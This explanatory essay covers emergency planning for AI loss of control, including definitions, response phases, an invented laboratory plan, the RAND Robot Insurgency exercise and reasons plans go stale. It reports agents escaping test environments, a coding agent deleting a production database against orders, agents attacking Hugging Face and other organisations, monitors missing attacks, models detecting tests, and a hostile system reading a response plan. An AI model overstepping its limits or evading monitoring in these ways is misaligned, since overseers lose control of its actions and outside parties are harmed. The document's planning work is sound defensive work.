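# Emergency response planning for AI loss of control, and why plans made in advance can fail as capabilities change

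## What loss of control means and what an emergency plan contains

An emergency plan for AI loss of control sets out what a company or government will do when an AI system acts outside human control. It specifies which observation starts the response, who decides, what they switch off and how. Such plans mainly concern AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or other software. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) describes agents as AI tools with the power to take action on their own. An agent may delete a file or send a payment by mistake before a person can intervene, whereas a person still decides what to do with a chatbot's wrong answer.

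### Definitions of loss of control

Writers on AI policy use "loss of control" for very different events. The strictest of the common definitions comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report distinguishes this from the unintended results that present systems sometimes produce. The severe case requires an AI system capable of undermining control, a tendency to use that capability harmfully, and a deployment that gives it the access to do so. Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary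 capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

Bengio and colleagues cover active loss of control, in which the AI system's own behaviour undermines oversight. They leave out passive loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. An emergency plan is of little use against the passive form because there is no obvious moment to raise the alarm.

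RAND, an American research institute, uses a broader definition. Its report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. This definition does not depend on how hard it is to regain control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses an even broader one, under which control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) complained of a "very wide spectrum" of meanings. Under the loosest, a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails qualifies. Journalists also tend to use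 the phrase in a weaker sense. For example, The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* applied it to the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, approached the problem through the events that people describe when they write about loss of control. Its researchers, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They kept passages that explained in some detail how an AI system could bring about a given outcome, and that fitted at least one of four existing definitions. This left 40 scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the economic damage. They then placed the 12 on two scales: severity, meaning how many people suffer and how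 badly, and persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From the result they derived three degrees:

- Deviation: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. Its upper limit is about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks.
- Bounded loss of control: an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
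- Strict loss of control: an event of maximal and permanent harm, such as human extinction. The remaining four scenarios belong here.

The cheapest of the 12 scenarios came to about $30 billion. From this, Stix and colleagues infer that "loss of control" does not properly cover Deviation, nor anything that AI systems had done by 2025. The numbers make this inference look stronger than it is, because people who write scenarios tend to choose dramatic ones, and keeping only outcomes with a dollar estimate favours disasters that economists have already studied. They also used the same dollar figure for both scales, so their chart cannot show an event that has cost little so far but is very hard to stop, which is arguably the event that an emergency planner most needs to catch.

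The terms for different degrees of loss of control are still useful. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the work, argues that each degree needs its own legal obligations and responses. Treating them alike makes people more likely to overreact to small failures and prepare too little for serious ones.

Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition. In one case that Stix and colleagues discuss, a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database although its instructions forbade any changes. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which, read literally, covers this case. Stix and colleagues reject that reading, partly because the Code uses the term only for risks with a significant impact on the European market.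 The case does not meet the Safety Report's definition, because people regained control easily. Under RAND's definition, it depends on what the database held. Losing a hospital's patient records might count, but losing a small shop's order history probably would not.

A plan that covers such cases has to be usable often and with little disruption. It needs recent backups, an engineer authorized to withdraw an agent's access, and a way to tell customers, and it cannot involve waking the chief executive every time. A plan for the strict definition alone can leave the database to the IT department, but it needs the authority to shut down whole data centres and a way to reach the government. Nobody knows that regaining control is extremely costly until somebody has tried, so the staff on duty cannot use the strict definition to decide when to begin. Stix and colleagues warn that the moment of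 loss may be hard to pinpoint and that some Deviations may be early warnings of something worse. It therefore makes sense to prepare for loss of control in the strict sense but start responding at much smaller signs.

### How an emergency plan differs from related documents

Most large AI developers already publish a safety framework, a set of rules on which safeguards a model needs before the company trains it further, uses it or releases it. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A safety framework responds to a capability that a test has found in a model, whereas an emergency plan responds to an event in progress. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) compare safety frameworks to building codes that prevent fires, rather than to fire escapes. Chinese law divides emergency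 management into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and they find that safety frameworks fit the first two phases, so response and recovery need other measures. Somani and colleagues examined the industry's frameworks in 2025 and found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should set off an emergency response.

Ordinary cybersecurity incident response is a closer model, and laboratories should build on it. The standard American guidance is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its definition of an incident is broad enough to cover a misbehaving agent, because it includes breaches of an organisation's own security policies. However, its examples all involve an attacker who steals passwords, floods a service with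 traffic or breaks into a network. An AI agent starts on the laboratory's own computers, with passwords that the laboratory gave it, and responders may have to shut down the system that the company exists to run. Somani and colleagues call firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient, and warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control over significant resources before anyone notices.

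A business continuity plan, by contrast, aims to keep essential work going through a disruption. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to start it, where needed, alongside the incident response. In an AI emergency the two are likely to conflict, because containment may itself cause the disruption. If a developer switches off a model that thousands of firms depend on, those firms need continuity plans that work without it.

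### The phases of response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a sequence of detection, verification, containment, removal of the threat ("threat neutralisation" in the paper) and recovery. This sequence closely follows NIST's older guidance for cyber incidents.

Detection happens when a monitoring system or a person notices something abnormal. Computer networks produce so many suspicious events that Nelson and colleagues recommend that software filter them before a person reviews them. During verification, staff establish whether the incident is real, how severe it is and how urgently they must act. An approved experiment, a faulty sensor or a human intruder can set off the same alarm as a runaway agent.

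Containment stops an incident from spreading, even if its cause remains. For the most severe cases, Gruetzemacher proposes containment measures in three classes of severity that target what an AI system needs to run, including data centres, networks and electricity. He accepts that the system may survive containment as long as it can no longer operate freely. Responders then have to remove the threat before they relax the measures, because lifting them too early restores the conditions in which the incident began. If the cause was an accident, such as a feedback spiral between several AI systems, disabling the link between them may be enough to remove the threat. But if an AI system is working against the responders, copies of it may remain elsewhere and become active again later.

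Recovery restores what the incident and the efforts to contain it have damaged. Gruetzemacher would judge recovery by how fast it is, whether it leaves governments functioning, and whether it keeps humanity's options open.

Real incidents do not follow this order. NIST's 2012 guide drew the phases as a cycle, at a time when most responses took a day or two. Nelson and colleagues replaced the cycle in 2025 because recovery now often takes weeks or months and organisations should share lessons while the response is still under way. AI incidents may also depart from the order because, as Gruetzemacher points out, some could develop faster than people can decide. A laboratory may then have to contain a suspected incident before verifying it, and accept some false alarms.

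### The parts of a plan and an invented example

An emergency plan has five parts. A trigger is an observation that starts a stated response. Authority is the power to order that response, assigned to one person and to a substitute in case the first cannot be reached. The actions are the steps in the response, and the resources are the people, equipment and contracts those steps require. Planning assumptions are statements about the world that must be true for a part of the plan to work.

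Nelson and colleagues cover most of this for cybersecurity. They recommend that organisations set criteria in advance for declaring incidents, consider naming a lead for each incident, and specify which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment. They do not list planning assumptions among the elements of an incident response policy. Many organisations probably leave these assumptions unwritten, known only to the people who wrote the plan.

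A hypothetical laboratory develops AI models in California, sells access to them in New York and Europe, and lets agents work overnight in a test environment, a group of computers with no connection to the rest of the company or to the internet. At 2 a.m. on a Sunday, its monitoring shows agents acting outside that environment. This scenario is realistic. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by leaving test environments.

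The laboratory has a one-page plan. Its reporting deadlines are real and come from the overview by Zhang and colleagues, but everything else is made up.

| Part | Emergency plan: agents outside their test environment. Approved in March 2026; next review in March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Monitoring shows an agent connecting to any computer outside the test environment, and two engineers on duty find no approved reason within 15 minutes. |
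| Authority | Either engineer on duty may stop the test and disconnect the test environment without asking anyone. The head of security may shut down all research computers. Only the chief executive may switch off the service to customers. If someone does not answer within 10 minutes, the named deputy decides. |
| Actions: containment | Stop the test. Disconnect the test environment. Cancel every password and access key that the agents held. Delete nothing. Telephone any outside organisation whose computers appear in the logs. |
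| Actions: removal of the threat | Search all company systems for copies of the agents and for accounts they created. Rebuild every affected computer. Two people who did not run the test confirm the result in writing. |
| Actions: recovery | Restart tests only when the heads of security and research have both signed. Hold a review within two weeks. |
| Actions: reporting | The lawyer on call checks the deadlines. California: 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York: 72 hours for safety incidents. EU Code of Practice: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. |
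| Resources | Two engineers on duty at all hours; a printed telephone list; telephones that do not use the company network; a copy of the logs that agents cannot reach; backups; a contract with an outside incident response firm. |
| Planning assumptions | 1. Monitoring sees every connection that an agent makes. 2. Agents cannot alter the logs or read the responders' messages. 3. Agents need at least an hour to do serious damage outside the test environment. 4. The engineers can investigate without help from the models they are shutting down. |

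The two engineers compare the alarm with the list of approved experiments and find nothing that explains it. At 2:15 a.m. they stop the test, and by 2:25 they have disconnected the test environment. One of them calls the head of security, who sees another company's address in the logs and phones that company. The engineers have acted before anyone can tell whether the event is a loss of control in the strict sense. If the disconnection holds and the damage is small, it was a Deviation, but if the agents' activity continues from somewhere else, it may be the beginning of something much worse.

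However, the engineers relied on all four assumptions. They disconnected the agents 25 minutes after the alarm, which is well before serious damage if the agents need an hour to cause it. If the agents need only ten minutes, the engineers can follow the whole plan correctly and still be too late.

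## The case for planning before a crisis

The engineers in the invented example could act within half an hour because someone had decided months earlier who may disconnect what. The case for doing this work in advance rests on four premises:

1. A loss of control event could happen while the plan is in force.
2. The harm could spread faster than people can improvise a response.
3. The legal powers, tools and contacts that responders need take longer to build than the event lasts.
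4. Preparing costs little compared with the loss it avoids.

The case for planning before a crisis holds only if all four conditions are met. For instance, people can work out a response as they go if harm spreads slowly, and a government does not need to seek new powers years ahead if it can obtain them within hours.

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, made an early version of this case to the US federal government. In one of their three scenarios, a developer under competitive pressure lets a new model do much of its AI research. Progress speeds up about tenfold, and the model becomes able to copy itself and resist shutdown. Some employees see the danger but do not know whom in government to tell. Several of the paper's ten recommendations address such ordinary gaps. They include a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews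 with developers' employees, auditors who work inside the companies, and emergency drills.

### Whether an event could come while the plan is in force

The best evidence for the first premise comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information from the companies about how they monitored those models. It assessed whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security measures. It expected the potential robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. A plan approved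 in March 2026, like the one in the example, would have been about four months old when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The companies took part voluntarily and could withdraw without public notice. They could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor very relevant. Any bias from these arrangements probably made the findings milder.

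A sceptic can accept all this and still reject the first premise, because a small rogue deployment that staff can switch off is not loss of control in the strict sense. The premise is well supported for small events, but the evidence for a severe event in the near future is much weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that many industry experts expect a major AI incident within six to 12 months, but it does not name them, and a major incident need not involve any loss of control. The evidence is enough to justify a plan that starts at small signs, but it leaves open how much a government should spend on measures that only the severe case would require.

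### Response time and the time until harm

The second premise can be put as a condition that a successful response has to meet:

**time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until serious harm**

The left side is the response time, which was 25 minutes in the invented example.

In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, detection alone took too long. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, dates the start of the main attack to 8 July and its peak to 11–13 July. OpenAI's internal monitoring raised an alert only on 19 July. Even if OpenAI had decided and acted instantly on the alert, its response would have come about a week after the peak.

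Advance work can shorten each of the three terms. OpenAI overhauled its response system after the incident, and Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes the result. On detection, the company says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, although an incident is easier to catch when its details are already known. To speed up decisions, OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity unless they identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes, so uncertainty leads to a pause instead of more discussion. For severe cases, it is aiming for fully automatic shutdown, which would remove the human decision.

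How quickly responders can shut down a powerful AI system depends on whether they know beforehand what to switch off, because such systems run across many computers and have no single off switch. Preparation can also give responders more time before serious harm occurs. An AI agent with fewer passwords takes longer to reach anything important, and a city that can run its water pumps by hand has more time before an attack on their software becomes dangerous.

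Detection is the weakest part of the response. In a test that Anthropic reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, the company's monitoring had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. According to Axios, it missed 20 of them every time and caught only eight every time. If monitoring misses an attack, the attack goes undetected until someone notices the damage, so a 30-minute rule is of little help.

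The timing condition also shows when a plan is useless. Suppose a prepared laboratory needs 25 minutes to respond and an unprepared one needs two days. Both would stop an agent that needed a month to cause serious harm, and neither would stop one that needed five minutes. The plan makes a difference only when the time until harm is between 25 minutes and two days. Nobody knows how many real events would fall in that range, which is a bigger problem for the second premise than doubts about whether AI systems can act quickly.

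Experience with large cyber incidents suggests that planning helps in a wide range of cases, because unprepared people respond slowly. RAND's *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents* lists the reasons: responders rarely get a warning, they do not know at first how far the incident extends, and few of them have handled a big one before. Major incidents also often begin like ordinary ones, which makes it hard to judge how large the first response should be.

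### Why powers, tools and contacts cannot wait

A quick decision achieves little if responders lack the legal power or technical means to carry it out. Somani and colleagues found such gaps at every stage they examined. They found no threshold for declaring an emergency, and no agreement on which AI capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. Detection relies on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with little outside checking, and a model may behave differently in tests than in use. Users can also modify open-source models without anyone monitoring the changes.

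Their recommendations include shared detection criteria, mandatory incident reporting, whistleblower protection, regular training exercises, and fast, flexible containment measures. Most of these are impossible to arrange during an incident. Mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection generally need legislation, which takes months at best, and training exercises only help if they happen before the incident.

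European officials ran into the same problem in three tabletop exercises, where the people who would respond to an emergency talk through an invented one. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional government-backed AI model for cyberattacks, which is misuse rather than loss of control. The officials could not decide what to protect first because they had no prior assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was. They depended on whatever the developer chose to tell them. They also needed help from other countries, but negotiations were too slow.

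International arrangements are particularly hard to improvise. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* notes that no international body coordinates responses to AI incidents and countries have no standard way of reporting incidents to each other. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, suggests preparing protocols that existing organisations could activate without waiting for states to agree. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI.

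Even modest preparations can take months. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents, a four-hour session with more than 50 experts. According to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*, the agency expected to publish the resulting playbook by the end of the year. Half a year is normal for a government document, but it is far too long to wait for a playbook during an attack.

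The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, favours rapid AI development and wants to avoid burdensome regulation. Its *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) nevertheless calls a wait-and-see approach "woefully inadequate" for many AI risks, because effective countermeasures take time to develop. CNAS wants the US government to build the capacity to notice new AI risks early, change policy quickly, and contain incidents.

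Chorev and Predd (2025) draw on history in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. The attacks of 11 September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine each overturned an American president's foreign policy. They argue that policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends but mostly failed to plan for the hardest outcomes, and then had to scramble. These cases illustrate the danger of being unprepared, but they include only crises that happened. A fair test would also count the disasters that governments planned for but that never came.

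A crisis can make institutions work faster than usual, which is some evidence against the third premise. Shamir and colleagues note that the invented crisis brought attention, money and political will that governments could use for lasting improvements. On 21 July, OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility for the break-in, and by 10 September, about seven weeks later, Axios could report on its new response system. That is quick for a large organisation. But the attack had reached its peak in less than a week, so the premise held in this case even though the company moved fast and needed no legislation.

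### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The most direct attempt to find out how a government would cope with loss of control is an exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Participants played the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former principals, ten were current or former government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

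In the first part, participants learned of a huge cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody could tell them who was responsible. In the second part, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

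In the first part, the participants' biggest difficulty was that they could not identify the attacker. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for instance around Taiwan. If it was a terrorist group, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They could not prepare to confront China and ask for its close cooperation at the same time, so a wrong guess could have ruled out the right response.

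They also doubted that the government could carry out a large shutdown. They did not know which systems were most vulnerable or how to take them offline safely, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. In the second part, they wanted to strike back at the agents but did not know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. One group realised that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would need to coordinate anything.

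Many participants thought that an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted three capabilities in place before such a crisis:

- Rapid analysis of AI models and cyberattacks, probably in partnership with AI companies, since most of the experts work there.
- More resilient critical infrastructure, with secure communications and backup systems.
- A detailed response plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and shutting them down.

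This is useful evidence that experienced people would feel unprepared, but it does not show that a plan would have helped, because no group played the same scenario with a plan for comparison. RAND's staff decided how far the agents spread during the week between the two parts, regardless of what the participants had recommended. The researchers also set out to learn which capabilities and playbooks participants would want, so it is not surprising that participants wanted playbooks.

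The four groups broadly agreed, so the findings are less likely to reflect the views of a few individuals, but all four faced essentially the same scenario. A later RAND report in the *Infinite Potential* series covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploited public anger over AI. Its players also took too long to identify the attacker, and the report again recommends playbooks and partnerships with AI developers. Because RAND used the same method, the later report only weakly confirms the earlier findings.

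An exercise like this is better at uncovering specific gaps, such as the government lacking a list of systems to disconnect first, because people can check afterwards whether those gaps exist. Smith and colleagues intend to repeat the scenario with participants who can identify the attacker quickly, and may give later groups ready-made playbooks to criticise. They would learn more by randomly assigning groups to play with or without a plan and measuring how long each group takes to reach a workable decision.

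### What preparation costs and what it might save

The fourth premise is also a condition:

**annual cost of preparing < annual probability of the event × loss that preparing avoids**

Suppose that a government spends $20 million a year on a response team, exercises and backup communications. An event would cause $10 billion of damage, and preparation would halve it, so the loss avoided is $5 billion. All of these numbers are invented. Whether the spending is worthwhile then depends on the probability:

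| Annual probability | Expected loss avoided per year | Compared with the cost of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 million | five times the cost |
| 0.4% | $20 million | equal to the cost |
| 0.1% | $5 million | a quarter of the cost |
| 0.01% | $0.5 million | one fortieth of the cost |

The government breaks even if the annual chance of an event is 0.4%, or one event in 250 years. Nobody can say with confidence whether the true figure is higher or lower. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher. These are not annual figures, so the comparison depends on the period they cover. A 10% chance spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year, which would justify the spending more than twice over, but spread over 50 years it is about 0.2% a year, which is too low. Unlike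 the example, the researchers' estimates also concern catastrophes so severe that an emergency plan may not help, and they leave out smaller incidents, where a plan would help most.

The right side of the condition is more useful if it counts only the loss that each measure would avoid. If it counts human extinction instead, the loss is so large that almost any probability justifies almost any budget, which does not help an official choose between a hotline and a second power grid.

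The case for planning early is most convincing for measures that would be useful even if no AI system ever escapes control. Participants in the Robot Insurgency exercise called some of their options, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure, "no-regret", meaning that they would take them whoever was behind the attack. RAND similarly argues that, for companies and countries, resilience protects profit margins and competitive positions even if AI turns out to be fairly safe. Exercises also take little time. RAND designed its own to need no preparation by the participants, so it mainly requires two hours from a dozen people.

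Other measures have drawbacks that do not appear in a budget. A laboratory that pauses its agents at every unexplained alarm will sometimes interrupt useful work when nothing is wrong. Participants in two of the Robot Insurgency runs worried that building shutdown switches into many networked products could harm security and civil rights. Governments can also abuse emergency powers. The fourth premise is therefore strong for backups, contact lists and exercises, but weaker for anything that gives someone the power to turn off large parts of the economy.

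### Objections to planning at all

One objection is that the whole threat is speculative. The people who know most about it often work for the companies that build AI, which makes their warnings unconvincing. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes, when they warn that AI could become vastly more powerful, the obvious reply is to ask why they are racing to build it. Their emergency planning can look self-interested too. According to Tom's Hardware, the laboratories' scenarios include how to educate Congress after a major incident. CNAS supports preparation but accepts that the United States should not base policies only on "speculative fears".

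Wasil and colleagues reply that planners need plausibility, not certainty, and that scientists may not fully agree about the danger until an emergency is very close. They are right not to require certainty, but plausibility is too weak a standard, because many disasters are plausible and no government can prepare thoroughly for all of them. The cost condition is a better test because it requires more evidence for expensive measures, such as a national shutdown system, than for cheap ones, such as a telephone list.

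The concern extends beyond American AI companies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics. Their inclusion does not make a catastrophe more likely, but it makes the concern hard to dismiss as marketing. The smaller version of the threat stopped being speculative in July 2026.

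Another objection is that people who plan for failure will try less hard to prevent it. A developer might release a riskier model because it trusts its ability to shut the model down, and a written plan that would not work can still make people confident. Prevention and preparation also compete for the same money and engineers. In the cost condition, prevention reduces the probability of losing control and preparation reduces the resulting loss, so each makes the other less valuable.

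This competition is a reason to compare preparation and prevention, but not to drop either. In the invented example, a 2% annual probability and $10 billion in damage give an expected loss of $200 million a year. Preparation halves that to $100 million, as would a safeguard that reduced the probability to 1%. Together they reduce it to $50 million, so the second measure still saves $50 million a year and is worth buying if it also costs $20 million. Some spending serves both purposes, since good monitoring and restricted access make an incident both less likely and easier to stop.

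Having an emergency plan could still make developers careless, and there is little evidence on how large this risk is. A developer can reduce it by assuming that no emergency plan exists when deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

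## Why a fixed plan loses validity as AI capabilities grow

An emergency plan is a claim that the prepared action will stop an incident if the trigger occurs and the planning assumptions hold. As AI systems become more capable, the facts behind a fixed plan change. An incident may begin without the trigger, an assumption may become false, or the action may come to involve more harm or expense than anyone will accept.

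Outdated plans are hard to spot partly because an "if" statement stays true even when its condition is no longer met. The invented laboratory's 25-minute response is fast enough if agents need an hour to do serious damage. That statement will be as true in 2030 as it was in March 2026, however fast agents have become by then. Someone rereading the plan will find the problem only if they compare its assumptions with what current models can do.

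### Six ways in which a plan breaks

**A barrier no longer holds.** The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with help from the American security company SpecterOps and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would get through. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that the two OpenAI models had got through in every completed run. The test made their task easier in several ways, but a laboratory that relied on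 such a network to confine an agent would have been wrong within the year, despite having expert opinion to support its choice.

**Harm comes sooner.** Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median time to solve Zero Energy as 42.6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about two months later. Suppose a security team needs 24 hours to detect an intruder, decide what to do and disconnect it. The team would stop a typical run of the older model with more than 18 hours to spare, but would be more than eight hours late for a typical run of the newer one. The timing condition from the case for early planning no longer holds, even though the team is as fast as before.

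**Triggers can stop working when models outgrow the scale.** Some triggers depend on a rating or a test score. OpenAI gives a model its highest cybersecurity rating, Critical, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, were rated High, one level below. OpenAI now rates both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. If a government's plan put a response team on standby whenever a model reached a higher rating than any before it, GPT-6 Astra would have set it off. GPT-6.2 Astra would not have, although it solved Zero Energy almost three times as fast, and no later model could, because there is no rating above Critical. Triggers based on tests can also fail because models recognise that they are being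 tested.

**Responders cannot follow all the agents.** In July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of these runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet. Two investigators splitting the records and spending ten minutes on each could read all 122 in about ten hours. But Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them agents. At the same speed, the two investigators would need almost a year of nonstop reading to get through the records of 100,000 agents. Software can do the reading, but then the responders rely on one AI system to check another. Individual records also might not reveal the case Gruetzemacher describes,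 in which many agents compete for electricity or money and use it up before people can intervene.

**Stopping the system becomes more disruptive.** Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). If Anthropic had to switch off its models during an incident, its engineers would lose their main tool for writing and repairing software when they most needed it. The invented laboratory's fourth assumption, that engineers can investigate without the models they are shutting down, would then probably be false. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, treats this kind of dependence as a milestone. It defines an "Automated Coder" as AI so useful that a leading company would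 rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. A chief executive in that position would still have the authority to order a shutdown but would be much less willing to use it. Gruetzemacher warns that whole societies could reach a similar point if people depend on AI for so long that they lose essential skills or cannot agree to switch it off.

**The system can read the plan.** An agent with administrator rights on a company's network can usually open the documents stored there, including the emergency plan. The invented plan states how long the engineers wait, whom they call and what they disconnect. A system working against them could use this to anticipate their response. Publishing a plan exposes it further, since developers train models on text from the internet. This is the most speculative of the six failures because it is the only one that requires a system that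 tries to defeat the responders. There may also be less need for secrecy. Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment measures and resilient infrastructure could deter a hostile system by making a takeover harder to plan, but they can only deter a system that knows about them.

### A simple model of how a plan expires

Suppose that each planning assumption fails at a constant monthly rate, independently of the others. The chance that one assumption with rate *r* still holds after *t* months is exp(−*rt*), where exp means the number 2.718… raised to the power in brackets. Because the assumptions are independent, their chances multiply, which means that the rates add up:

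**chance that all assumptions still hold after t months = exp(−t × sum of the rates)**

If a plan depends on eight assumptions that each fail at a rate of 3% a month, the combined rate is 0.24 a month. The chance that all eight still hold after a year is exp(−12 × 0.24), or about 6%. The table compares this plan with one that has half as many assumptions and one whose assumptions fail more slowly. All the rates are invented.

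| Plan | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight assumptions, 3% a month each | 79% | 49% | 24% | 6% |
| Four assumptions, 3% a month each | 89% | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| Eight assumptions, 1% a month each | 92% | 79% | 62% | 38% |

An assumption with a 3% chance of failing each month has about a 70% chance of lasting the year. A manager who reviews eight such assumptions one at a time could reasonably consider each fairly safe, but the chance that all eight still hold falls below half within three months.

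Jack Clark applies the same arithmetic to AI systems that train their own successors, as The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports. If a method for making these systems safe is 99.9% accurate in each generation, its accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 60% after 500.

The 6% is the chance that nothing in the plan is out of date, not the chance that the plan works. The invented laboratory's engineers can still disconnect the test environment even if they need AI help with their investigation, but if monitoring misses the agents' connections, nobody starts the response. A planner therefore needs to know which assumptions the whole response depends on, but the formula treats them all alike.

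It is also unrealistic to treat the assumptions as independent, since one new model can break several at once. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, got through a strong barrier and did so quickly. If assumptions tend to fail together, the formula underestimates the chance that all of them still hold. If all eight always failed together, that chance after a year would be 70%, the same as for a single assumption. But simultaneous failures leave responders worse off, because their fallback measures fail along with the main ones.

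The rates are not constant either. Assumptions about capability tend to fail abruptly when a new model arrives. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's July model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra, released about two months later, succeeded in every run it completed. The average rate may also rise as progress speeds up. If all eight rates doubled halfway through the year, the 6% would fall to about 1%.

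The formula also starts at 100%, as if every assumption were true on the day the plan was approved. But an assumption can be wrong from the start. In Zero Energy, a faulty router setting that AISI's own review missed gave the models access to internal systems from the beginning. If planners are 95% sure of each of eight independent assumptions, the chance that all eight are true on the first day is only 66%.

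The model is therefore too crude to predict when a laboratory's plan will expire, but it does show that a plan with many assumptions can fail much sooner than any one of them would on its own. In the model, removing assumptions helps as much as making them more durable, so cutting eight assumptions to four has the same effect as halving the rate at which each one fails.

### How fast capabilities are growing

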